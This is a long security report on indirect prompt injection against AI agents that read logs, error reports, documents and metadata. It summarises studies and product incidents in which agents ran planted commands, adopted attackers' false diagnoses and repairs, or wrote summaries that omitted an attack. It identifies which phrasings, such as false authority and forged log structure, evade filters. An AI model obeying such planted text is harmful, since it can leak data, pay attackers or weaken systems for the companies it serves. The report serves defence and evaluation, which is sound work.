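Attackers were writing false log entries long before language models existed, often to hide a break-in from investigators. One precaution is to enforce a strict format so that an outsider's text can't pass for a separate entry. Pasquini and colleagues point out that this doesn't protect an agent, because the planted text can stay in its proper field and still mislead the model.

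### Why staff treat logs as internal records

A company's own software writes its logs and stores them on the company's systems, so a log looks like an internal record, unlike an email, which arrives from outside. *The Trifecta* (2025), a report by the security company Tenable, describes logs as "typically passive artifacts". According to Pasquini and colleagues, earlier researchers studying agents that run IT systems also assumed that this data was trustworthy.

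*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that a cloud provider should record requests faithfully, including an attacker's wording. A faithful log is good evidence that somebody submitted the text, but no evidence that the text is true.

Models can make the same mistake. In one test described below, the model Devstral 2 justified running a planted command on the grounds that "the resolution is documented in the logs".

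### LogJack's test of eight models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested what happens when an agent that repairs cloud systems reads a log containing a planted command. Shah wrote 32 attack items and 10 harmless controls and placed them among realistic entries in five kinds of log or report. The attacks were meant to make the agent, for example, widen someone's access rights, send data out or run an outsider's program. The test software intercepted every command before it could run.

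Eight models each attempted every item five times, making 160 attack trials per model under each set of instructions. One set told the model to investigate and fix problems. Another added that it should only report its findings, without making any fixes. The table shows how often each model tried to run the planted command exactly as written, and how often it tried to run any command that Shah's software classed as dangerous.

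| Model | Planted command, allowed to fix | Planted command, told only to investigate | Any dangerous command, attack items, allowed to fix | Any dangerous command, harmless items, allowed to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
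| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

When told only to investigate, most of the models almost never ran the planted command, but Llama still ran it in 30 percent of trials. A company therefore can't assume this instruction will work on the model it uses. The instruction also rules out repairs, which may be why the company wanted the agent.

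Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command and pointed out the injection in 72 percent of trials, but in 19 percent it tried to run some other dangerous command. It ran none on the harmless items, so the planted text probably influenced it even when it didn't obey. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

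Shah wrote all the attack items by hand and identified dangerous commands with unvalidated text patterns. The agent could also submit any command, whereas many companies would restrict it. The exact rates therefore don't apply to other agents, but the difference between the two sets of instructions is too large for the scoring to explain.

### Acting on harmless entries

Llama ran dangerous commands on 44 percent of the harmless items, which contained no attack. Some of these items were reports of already resolved incidents that listed the steps staff had taken. Shah included them to see whether a model would repeat the steps.

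The furniture maker could lose money this way even without an attack. Suppose a payment to Harrow fails because of a bank error, and the log records that a clerk sent the £4,200 again the next morning. An agent asked to look into the failure might read the clerk's action as the recommended fix and pay Harrow a second time.

Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless items as on attacks. Part of the problem, then, is that the model readily acts on whatever is in a log, and better injection detection would not fix that. Telling the models only to investigate did help here. Under that instruction, none of them ran a dangerous command on a harmless item.

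### Filters that miss text inside a log

Shah also ran the log entries through several input filters. Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attack items, the one with the most obvious wording, and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source filter from ProtectAI caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless item. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect what tools return, so it never examined the logs. Shah works at Amazon but did the study independently.

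The filters detected the planted text when Shah submitted it without the surrounding log, although the paper gives no detailed figures for this comparison. Shah argues that the log hides the command from filters because developers train them on familiar injection phrases, and because timestamps, service names and error codes make a command look like ordinary technical material. Much of the legitimate text in a real repair log does consist of commands and advice about running them.

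Log length might also matter, because a short planted passage is a small part of what the filter receives. But Pasquini and colleagues gave filters each line separately and still got poor results. Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every planted passage, and a third filter, DataSentinel, missed 85 percent. None of the three wrongly flagged a clean line. The planted text explained a fault rather than giving a typical injected command, so wording and log formatting may each weaken a filter.

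Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that its reward programme doesn't cover ways around its AI safety filters, however serious.

### False claims in security logs

Companies also use logs to detect break-ins. When an alert arrives, a security team searches the logs for evidence and decides whether to act. Agents now do some of this work. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) warns that a closed alert may get no further review, so an agent that wrongly dismisses an attack can let it continue.

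In these cases, the attacker writes part of the evidence, because the log records the attacker's requests. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested whether text in such a request could make a model overlook the attack. They used one older model, GPT-4o mini, and had it classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. They tested each of these three tasks with four types of planted text and four levels of defence, for 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones.

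Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions never got a malicious entry classified as harmless. Text made to look encoded failed at every task. The two types that worked were false claims of authority, such as a note supposedly from the security team, and forged structure, which imitates the end of the log or an official verdict.

The first defence put a tag around each field and told the model the contents were untrusted. The second also removed suspicious keywords. The third used the tags and limited the model to a few fixed answers. The table gives the attack success rates for the two types of injected text that worked.

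| Task and planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and keyword removal | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

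Across all 48 conditions, the average success rate fell from 26.6 percent with no defence to 11.8 percent with fixed answers, the best of the three defences on this measure. But half of those conditions used the two weak types of text, which lowers the averages. For the two types in the table, the average was 50.5 percent with no defence, 22.5 percent with keyword removal and 23.5 percent with fixed answers. Fixed answers did better than keyword removal overall only because they blocked more of the blunt commands.

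When the model had to classify log entries, fixed answers worked less well than tags alone against false claims of authority. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the false claim has already influenced the model by the time the software restricts its answer, and that forcing a choice then leads it to label more entries "harmless".

Summaries were the easiest output to corrupt because a model can mislead by leaving something out. In the condition with 96 percent success, the summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but they never explicitly labelled the entry harmless. Software that checks summaries for a false verdict would have missed nearly all of them. If the furniture maker's finance manager gets a weekly summary of rejected invoices, they could just as easily fail to notice that a suspicious one was left out.

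Pandey and Bhujang generated their logs artificially and tested a model that had no tools. They also built a simple simulator from earlier research. It predicted that blunt commands would succeed 92 percent of the time at classification, but the actual rate was zero. Their own figures may become outdated just as quickly.

### A false explanation with a repair attached

Pasquini and colleagues tested agents, built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that could investigate a fault over many steps. The agents managed a simulated social network, shop and hotel booking system. The attacker could use only the services' public pages and knew nothing about the agents. The attacker planted text containing a plausible but false explanation for an error and a repair that would make the system less secure.

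The agents recommended or carried out the attacker's repair in 90 percent of 180 trials. Ten standard injection phrases never worked, even in the setup that had been easiest to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in about half of those attempts and ignored it in most of the others.

This is closer to data injection than to a planted command, because the agent accepts a stranger's account of the cause. Harrow's sentence about purchase-order checks would work the same way.

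The agents sometimes made the false explanation more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the company's web server, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and added it to the diagnosis. A person reviewing the proposed repair would have found this correct internal detail in it and might have trusted the rest.

Attacks succeeded 84 percent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96 percent against GPT-4o. The hotel system was the hardest to attack, with attacks succeeding 82 percent of the time, because its logs kept only the URLs of requests, and URL encoding garbled the planted text. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The researchers checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes.

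All three studies tested models that their developers have since replaced. The newest were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are well behind Anthropic's current models.

### Tests on commercial products

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) reports the same weakness in a finished product, an assistant that explains log entries to Google's cloud customers. Tenable sent a web request containing an injection to a test system, which logged it. When a user asked about the log, the assistant included the attacker's phishing link in its summary. The user could see the injected text only by expanding the details of the prompt.

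Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google confirmed a fix the following March. The assistant now shows web addresses as plain text instead of clickable links. This makes a phishing link easier to recognise, but it doesn't stop the model from reading an outsider's text or writing a misleading summary.

CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* reports an April 2026 case in which the security company Noma used injected instructions to make the assistant in Grafana, a popular monitoring product, leak private data. Noma said the attack needs no action by the user. Grafana's security chief disputed this, saying the user would have to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had warned that they were malicious. Grafana fixed the flaw and knew of no criminal use. If Grafana's account is right,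 the attack would rarely work on an attentive user.

The most serious product test, in June 2026, involved Sentry, which collects error reports from websites and apps. Sentry accepts reports from anyone who has a project's key, and companies publish that key in their websites' code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes how the security company Tenet sent false reports containing a command formatted like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent ran the command with the developer's privileges.

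Tenet reported an 85 percent success rate on agents that included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It also found 2,388 organizations with keys that would let outsiders submit false error reports, though some of those organizations may not let an agent read the reports. Muncaster reports that Tenet confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets. Tenet sells security for agents, and neither article gives the number of attempts behind the 85 percent.

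The agents ran the command even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. In Shah's tests, an instruction not to carry out fixes worked on most models. The products and attacks differed, but so did what the models had to do to comply. To ignore untrusted data, a model first has to recognise it, and a report from Sentry looks trustworthy. A model can follow an instruction not to carry out fixes without working out who wrote the text.

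Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible", and instead added a filter for one specific string. Its position is understandable, because an error tracker has to accept reports from strangers' browsers. The company using the agent can still decide what the agent may do after reading those reports. Shah recommends read-only access where possible and human approval for any change.

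### Replacing outsiders' text before the agent reads it

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, relies on software writing most log entries to a fixed pattern. Before the agent goes into service, the company sends a harmless marker through every public form and page it can find, then searches the logs for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. A language model drafts a template for each type of entry, and the researchers advise having a person check the templates.

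From then on, software replaces the contents of those fields before the agent reads the log. A user name becomes a label such as "User 12", and the same name always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused forty errors. The original log stays intact for people to inspect.

When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. The defence also had little effect on ordinary performance. Over 36 runs on simulated faults, an agent completed 18 tasks without it and 17 with it. Its main weakness is incomplete coverage, because any field the marker doesn't reach keeps its original text. Some log entries also have no regular structure for a template to match.

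An agent that investigates rejected invoices may need the text more than these agents did. If Harrow's tax number is missing a digit, replacing it with a label hides the reason for the rejection. The accounting software could instead describe the fault without repeating Harrow's input, for example by logging "eight digits received, nine expected".

When the agent must see the original text, *Agentic Cloud Decoys* proposes separating the fields the provider generates from those a client supplies. Software would then limit the length of the client's fields, mark where they begin and end, and tell the model that they contain data. This keeps more information than AIOpsShield does, but it depends on the model treating the marked text as data. In one of Pandey and Bhujang's summary tests, the model still failed 75 percent of the time when tags were the only defense.

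Another approach is to show the model very little of the log. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, a tool in which a model reads a few sample lines and writes a program to search the rest. An attacker's line can influence the model only if it is among the samples. The program's output can still contain text written by outsiders, though, and that text could influence another agent that reads it.

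A company can also compare the log with other evidence. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) suggests checking whether logs agree with performance measurements and records of how requests moved through the system. It also warns that sources can agree and still be wrong. In Harrow's case, the support agent could check whether other suppliers' invoices had passed the purchase-order check that week. If they had, the check was probably working, and there would be no reason to turn it off.

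## Which channels tests, filters and guidance leave out

The furniture maker's clerk reads Harrow's emails, and researchers often test agents with emails. The clerk doesn't read a PDF's properties or the error log, and fewer researchers test those. Three questions help to identify a channel that a company may have overlooked:

1. Can outsiders write to it?
2. Do staff normally see what outsiders write there?
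3. Do tests and filters cover it?

A channel is overlooked if the answers to the three questions are yes, no and no. A hidden column in a spreadsheet might be overlooked, but the visible text of an email isn't. The answers can change, though. If an agent starts processing the mailbox before anyone opens it, staff may no longer see the emails.

A company can answer the first two questions by looking at its own systems. Answering the third depends on public benchmarks and on what filter vendors say their products check.

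### What the main benchmarks contain

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), by McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu of the AI security company Preamble, describes BIPIA as the first comprehensive benchmark for indirect prompt injection. BIPIA puts injected instructions in outside content such as web pages and emails. InjecAgent, released in 2024, puts them in the text that simulated tools return. Agent Security Bench covers poisoned memory as well as attacks through tools, and AgentDojo includes emails and files.

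A benchmark can include files without testing how an agent opens them. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to pay a bill, much like Harrow's invoice, but the bill is plain text. It has no separate page image, text layer or hidden properties, so the task doesn't test what can go wrong when software converts a file. NIST used AgentDojo for its hijacking tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so those results have the same limit.

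Newer tests fill some of the gaps. Shah's LogJack covers logs, Thienpreecha and Subramanian's CrackedPDFs covers hidden PDF text, and Liu and colleagues tested Office files. But their separate results don't show which channel is most dangerous.

Researchers also know about more channels than they test. McHugh and colleagues list metadata fields, databases and API responses among the possible routes for an injection. Ma and colleagues list file names as another route but don't test them.

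### What four filters check

Whether Google's Model Armor can check a scanned document depends on the file's format. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the filter can check text in PDFs, Word documents, spreadsheets and presentations. It can also check JPEG, PNG and BMP images of up to 4 MB, but not images inside other files. Model Armor can therefore check the picture if Harrow sends a scanned invoice as a JPEG, but if Harrow sends the same scan as a PDF, the filter can check only the text layer, which the scan may not have.

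Coverage also depends on how a company connects the filter to its agent. Google Cloud offers six ready-made connections between its filter, Model Armor, and other services. The one for Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, accepts documents, but the other five check only text. A developer can also call Model Armor directly to check text, documents and images, but it then only reports what it finds, and the developer's own software has to do the blocking.

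Microsoft's Prompt Shields seems better suited to an invoice agent because it specifically checks for instructions in third-party content, such as documents, emails and web pages. It can check this content in the user's input or in a tool's response. However, the check on tool responses is still in preview and is available only for agents built with Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service. Developers also have to include it in the agent's settings. According to an unofficial copy of another Microsoft page, the check works with only eight tools.

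Documents in the user's input can also go unchecked. In its instructions for an older version of the Foundry portal, Microsoft tells developers to mark where each document begins and ends so that the filter can check it for indirect attacks. A developer who pastes Harrow's invoice into the prompt without these markers could lose that protection without noticing.

AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as user prompts. With two of the ways to call a model, the Guardrails filter checks for attacks only in text that the developer has tagged as user input, and if nothing is tagged, it doesn't check for them at all. A developer who took the definition literally would tag the clerk's request but not Harrow's invoice, so the filter wouldn't check the invoice.

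AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* acknowledges that outside data can influence an agent before the guardrails examine it. The post's sample code for checking what tools return reads only text, so an image from a tool would get through unchecked. The code also applies the guardrail's rules for output, but AWS's example settings apply the prompt-attack filter only to input. Anyone who copies the code should test whether it catches an injection in a tool's response.

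AWS has since begun letting companies run the checks at a gateway between an agent and its tools, according to its June announcement, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). This could cover the logs that Amazon's filter skipped in Shah's tests, if the agent gets its logs through the gateway. Developers can also run the prompt-attack check by itself, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026).

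Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a small model that checks any text a developer gives it, up to 512 tokens at a time. Meta recommends splitting longer text into pieces. By Anthropic's figures, a three-page PDF contains about 1,000 tokens, so a developer who checked only the first piece would miss about half the text.

The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard had a separate label for injections, which Meta recommended using in a stricter filter for third-party content (*Prompt Guard 86M*). Meta dropped that label from the second version, which flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions (*Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*). A note on Harrow's invoice asking software to mark the invoice as urgent doesn't override anything, so the filter may treat it as harmless.

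All four products look for instructions, so they aren't designed to catch data injection. Microsoft, Google and AWS also don't list file names, document properties or an agent's saved notes among the content their filters check. A developer could submit any of these as text but would have to think of it.

### What the guidance names

In a March playbook on detecting prompt abuse, Microsoft (2026) names documents, web pages, emails and chats as places where attackers hide instructions, and gives a calendar invitation as an example. The benchmarks already cover most of these channels.

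The furniture maker's agent is probably more exposed to attack through the new invoices strangers send it every day than through its user, a clerk whose instructions rarely change. AWS's guidance on agents calls user inputs the "primary attack vector", which may be true of a public chatbot.

Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* reproduces OWASP's separate list of ten risks for agents. Most headings describe what can go wrong, such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and cascading failures. A few point to a channel, including memory poisoning and insecure communication between agents. A company could read all ten without thinking of file names or error messages.

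NIST's examples of agent hijacking describe the damage, and David C's article for the NCSC explains why models confuse instructions with data. Both apply to any text an agent reads, so a company has good reason to check every channel, but it still has to identify them.

### Which channels are overlooked

The table applies the three questions to 13 channels. The ratings are this report's own, based on the benchmarks and filters above and the experiments in earlier sections.

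| Channel | Can outsiders write to it? | Do staff normally see it? | Tests | Filters | Overlooked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email text | Yes | Yes, if someone opens the email | General benchmarks | All four can check the text | No |
| Web pages | Yes | Only if someone visits the page | General benchmarks | All four can check the text | No |
| Calendar invitations | Yes | Usually | General benchmarks and product demonstrations | Can check the text | No |
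| Support tickets | Yes | Usually | Product demonstrations | Can check the text | Partly |
| PDF text layers | Yes | No | Specialised tests | Model Armor opens PDFs; the others may need extracted text | Partly |
| Scans and photographs | Yes | Yes | Specialised tests | Model Armor and Bedrock check some images | Partly |
| Comments, hidden cells and alternative text | Yes | Rarely | A few specialised tests | Depends on what the extraction software keeps | Yes |
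| Document properties | Yes | Rarely | Very few | Not listed | Yes |
| File names | Yes | Yes | Very few | Not listed | Partly |
| Supplier records and API responses | Some fields | Rarely | General benchmarks, mostly using commands | Some tool responses, for commands | Partly |
| Retrieved documents | Sometimes | Rarely | Specialised tests | Some tool responses and searches | Partly |
| Saved notes and summaries | Indirectly | Rarely | Agent Security Bench and a few others | Not listed | Yes |
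| Logs and error messages | Through failed requests | Rarely, unless something breaks | A few recent tests | Some tool responses | Yes |

Coverage doesn't mean that a filter works, as the earlier tests on PDFs and logs showed.

The four channels marked "yes" aren't equally dangerous either. Logs are a greater concern than document properties, which had no effect on the chatbots that Ma and colleagues tested.

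### A review of 100 agents

A published security review might make these gaps easier to find. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, June 2026) scored 100 agents that companies can already buy or use. The project, known as AIRQ, is led by Adversa AI, an agent security company.

For its *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Adversa AI used AI software to collect public documents and calculate the scores, and people reviewed the results that the software flagged. The scores reflect each agent's default settings. The reviewers didn't attack any of the agents, and the report states that the review is neither a penetration test nor a hands-on audit.

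Each agent received three scores. Attack surface (*A*, 1 to 10) measures how easily an attacker could compromise the agent, blast radius (*B*, 1 to 10) measures how much damage this could cause, and *D* (0 to 15) measures the agent's defences. Forty-four percent of the agents met the defence threshold of 7, made up of 11 percent with an attack surface of at least 5 and 33 percent with a smaller one.

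Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) wrongly reported in its headline that only 11 percent of agents "survive a single hostile document". Nobody gave the agents a hostile document, and the 11 percent figure leaves out well-defended agents with a small attack surface.

The review also combines the three scores into one:

AIRQ score = *B* × (*A* × *D* / 7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

When *D* is 7, the overall score equals *B*. With these same defences, an agent that could do a lot of damage (*B* = 8) scores 8, which Adversa AI labels "minimal risk", while one that could do little damage (*B* = 2) scores 2, or "critical risk". Adversa AI intends the score to show how much capability an agent's defences can support, but a company buying an invoice agent would usually prefer the one that could do less damage.

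The review also can't be used to identify overlooked channels, because it gives each agent a single score for all outside data, including emails, web pages, files and messages. Neelou and colleagues' introduction mentions that a log line can act as an instruction, but logs aren't among the examples for that score. Adversa AI also has low confidence in its input-filter scores, which often rely on inference or vendors' claims.

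### What the gaps mean

These gaps may hide real weaknesses. Neelou and colleagues advise companies to treat an agent's clean record as a sign that nobody has examined it closely. Experiments on logs and Office files support this, since they revealed serious problems. But researchers who find nothing are less likely to publish, so the published results probably make neglected channels look worse than they are.

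Another reading is that companies should put less effort into channels that criminals rarely attack. Most of the criminal attempts described earlier arrived by email, so a company with little time should probably start with email.

However, it is hard to know which channels criminals rarely attack. Barracuda, Proofpoint and Sublime Security all sell email protection, so they are much more likely to notice a malicious email than a planted sentence in a customer's error log.

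The number of attacks investigators find is roughly the number that occur multiplied by the share they detect. Suppose attackers plant 100 injections in emails and 100 in logs. If investigators detect half of those in emails and 1 percent of those in logs, they will find 50 in emails and one in logs. Emails would look 50 times as dangerous as logs, even though attackers targeted both equally.

The number of published studies on a channel is also a poor measure of its risk. Researchers may choose PDFs because academic papers are easy to collect, or email because a public benchmark already includes it, so the count reflects how much attention a channel has received. Risk depends on how often attackers use the channel, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

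AIRQ's scores partly depend on how much attention researchers have given an agent. A published attack on an agent can add up to 2 points to that agent's base score for outside data. If two agents have the same design and a base score of 2, a published attack on one can raise its overall attack surface score by 0.56 points out of 10, which makes the agent that researchers have ignored look safer.

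How much evidence a company needs before protecting a channel should depend on how much work the protection takes. Removing document properties that an invoice agent never uses takes very little, so the company needn't wait for an attack. Replacing outsiders' text in logs takes more. It is probably worth doing for an agent that can change the accounting system's settings, even if nobody has reported an attack, but it is less urgent for one that only counts errors.

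### Questions for listing a company's channels

A company can use these questions to list the channels that reach its own agent:

1. **What does the model receive?** Save the full context from several real jobs, including some that failed, and work out who could have written each part.
2. **Where else does outsiders' text go?** Extend Pasquini and colleagues' marker test beyond logs. Put a different marker in every field a supplier can fill in, including file names, properties and comments, and search the agent's context, document indexes and saved notes as well as the logs.
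3. **Who sees the text before the agent acts?** If a clerk sees only the agent's summary, count the original text as unseen.
4. **Which filter checks it, and in what form?** Find out whether the filter receives the original file, a page image or only the extracted text. Also check whether it blocks what it finds. Google recommends starting Model Armor in a mode that only logs detections, and someone has to remember to turn on blocking later.
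5. **What happens if the filter can't check something?** Model Armor reports a failure if it receives an image in a region where it doesn't support image checks. The company's software needs a rule for whether the agent should stop or carry on.
6. **What has changed since the last check?** Repeat the marker test after changing the model, the cloud provider, a tool or the software that reads files.
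7. **What can the agent do after reading the text?** Record every tool it can use at that point, including tools it doesn't need for the job.

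## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Some injected text will probably reach the furniture maker's agent, however carefully the company lists its channels. The outcome then depends on whether the model follows that text and, if it does, on what the agent can do.

### How well current models resist

AI companies train their models to ignore injected instructions, and some publish test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) includes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan held public competitions in which people attacked AI agents, then selected 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models. In the benchmark's 37 scenarios, the attacker tries to cause harm such as a leak of private data or an unintended payment.

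An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1 percent of cases with one attempt, 0.7 percent with ten, and 1.0 percent with 15. Most successes came when the agent operated a computer through its screen. When the agent called tools, as an invoice agent does, the rate after 15 attempts was 0.0 percent. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2 percent, and most were between 24 and 53 percent.

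Gray Swan updates the benchmark, so scores from different months aren't comparable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 at its release. The September card gives 4.8 percent for the same model. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, so the test had probably become harder.

Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security, and also reports tests with stronger attackers. For coding and computer use, it used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that practises on the test scenarios. For web browsing, professional testers developed attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows Fable 5.1's results without and with Anthropic's additional safeguards against injection.

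| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

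The high coding rates come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives requests that a safety classifier flags as possible hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, the classifier diverted about 64 percent of requests, and every successful attack was against the older model. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so this result doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them too.

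An invoice agent should rarely trigger a classifier that detects hacking. But a company that chooses one model may sometimes get answers from a weaker one, so it needs to test the whole service it will use.

Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card.

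OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13 percent on resisting indirect injections and 99.99 percent on direct ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the indirect score is the share of single attempts that failed, about 2.9 percent succeeded. That would be much higher than Fable 5.1's 0.1 percent, but the two models may not have faced the same attacks.

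The security company PromptArmor does not give a comparable rate for Google's newer models, but it says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model is hard to attack but not immune.

### Two hundred hostile documents

Even a low success rate can be a problem for an agent that reads documents all day. Suppose each hostile document has a 0.5 percent chance of misleading the furniture maker's agent. If the attempts are independent, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the chance that at least one of 200 such documents succeeds:

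1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

The 200 documents could come from 200 strangers over several years rather than from one persistent attacker. Better training still helps, because a success rate of 0.05 percent per document would reduce the chance of at least one success to about 10 percent.

Real attack attempts are often not independent. In a test of the older Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat in March, a single attempt against an agent operating a computer succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an 86 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries, but the actual rate after 200 tries was 78.6 percent, probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. In a coding test, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

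The calculation can therefore overstate the danger from an attacker who keeps making similar attempts and understate the danger from one who learns from each failure. When researchers let attackers adapt to a published defence, the attackers usually get past it, even if it stopped nearly every attack in its original tests.

### Designs that expect the model to be wrong

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that a model may obey whatever it reads. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, its design should prevent that text from triggering any action with serious consequences. They describe several ways to do this, all of which make the agent less flexible.

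The simplest precaution is to give an agent only the permissions its job requires. If the invoice agent's login can't edit supplier records, no invoice can make it change Harrow's bank details. The accounting system has to enforce this limit, because a rule in the system prompt is just more text that the model may disregard. But the agent still needs some permissions, such as drafting payments, and an attacker can try to misuse those.

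A fixed plan limits how outside text can influence an agent's actions. An ordinary agent chooses each step after reading the previous result, so a sentence on Harrow's invoice can affect every later step. In a plan-first design, the model writes the complete plan from the clerk's request before it reads the invoice, and ordinary software then carries out the plan. If the plan doesn't include sending an email, nothing on the invoice can add that step.

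A separate model with no tools can read the invoice and fill in a form with the supplier's name, the amount and the date. An injected command can make this model fill in the form wrongly, but the model can't send money or change the plan.

Source tracking deals with those wrong values. Software labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label attached as the agent copies, combines or summarises the data. Before a tool runs, the software checks whether the tool may use data from that source.

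CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating prompt injections by design* (2025), combines a fixed plan, a separate reading model and source tracking. One model turns the user's request into a program, and another interprets outside text but can't change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. For example, a rule for sending money could require that the account number come from a trusted source. *SPA* points out that CaMeL's protection depends on somebody writing complete and correct rules for each tool.

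### How SPA checks a plan

*SPA*, which Dylan Girrens and Guangjing Wang of the University of South Florida released in August 2026, extends this approach to agents that keep information between tasks. Its planning model runs once per request, before any tool runs. It writes the plan in a language with only six kinds of step: retrieving stored data, calling a tool, asking the separate model to read something, showing a result, choosing between two branches, and repeating steps. Because the language is so limited, software can trace how data will move through the plan before the agent acts.

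Every value has two labels. Its confidentiality, *c*, represents how sensitive it is, and its integrity, *i*, represents how far the agent should trust it. On a simple scale from low to high, the labels of two values combine like this:

(*c*₁, *i*₁) combined with (*c*₂, *i*₂) = (max(*c*₁, *c*₂), min(*i*₁, *i*₂))

A result computed from two values is as sensitive as the more sensitive one and only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy one. Suppose the agent compares Harrow's quote, which is untrusted, with a competitor's confidential price from the company's own records. The comparison is both confidential and untrusted, so the agent can't email it to Harrow or use it in any action that requires trusted data.

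A tool may run only if its inputs are no more confidential than it is allowed to receive and at least as trustworthy as it requires. A value never becomes more trustworthy because a model has read or summarised it, so a summary of Harrow's email is as untrusted as the email.

The software applies the same rule to decisions. If the plan is to pay today when an invoice is marked urgent, the payment depends on Harrow's text, even if the account number comes from a trusted record. If payments require trusted data, the software rejects the plan.

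If a plan fails the checks, SPA stops without asking the planning model to try again. An agent that kept revising its plan might eventually find an unsafe version that passed. However, a small mistake in a legitimate plan also ends the task.

SPA stores the results of completed tasks with their labels. When the planning model handles a later request, it sees only a description of each stored item, such as "invoice details from Monday". This would help with the saved note that says "Harrow: pay within 10 days", because the planning model wouldn't read the note and any step that used it would inherit its low integrity.

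### Security results and lost work

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attack attempts, using GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. Every version of SPA had a fixed plan and a separate reading model. Some versions also tracked sources, and some hid the descriptions of installed tools from the planning model in case an attacker had altered them.

| Version of SPA | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
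|---|---|---|
| No source tracking | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Source tracking | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| No source tracking, tool descriptions hidden | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Source tracking, tool descriptions hidden | 6.7% | 0.0% |

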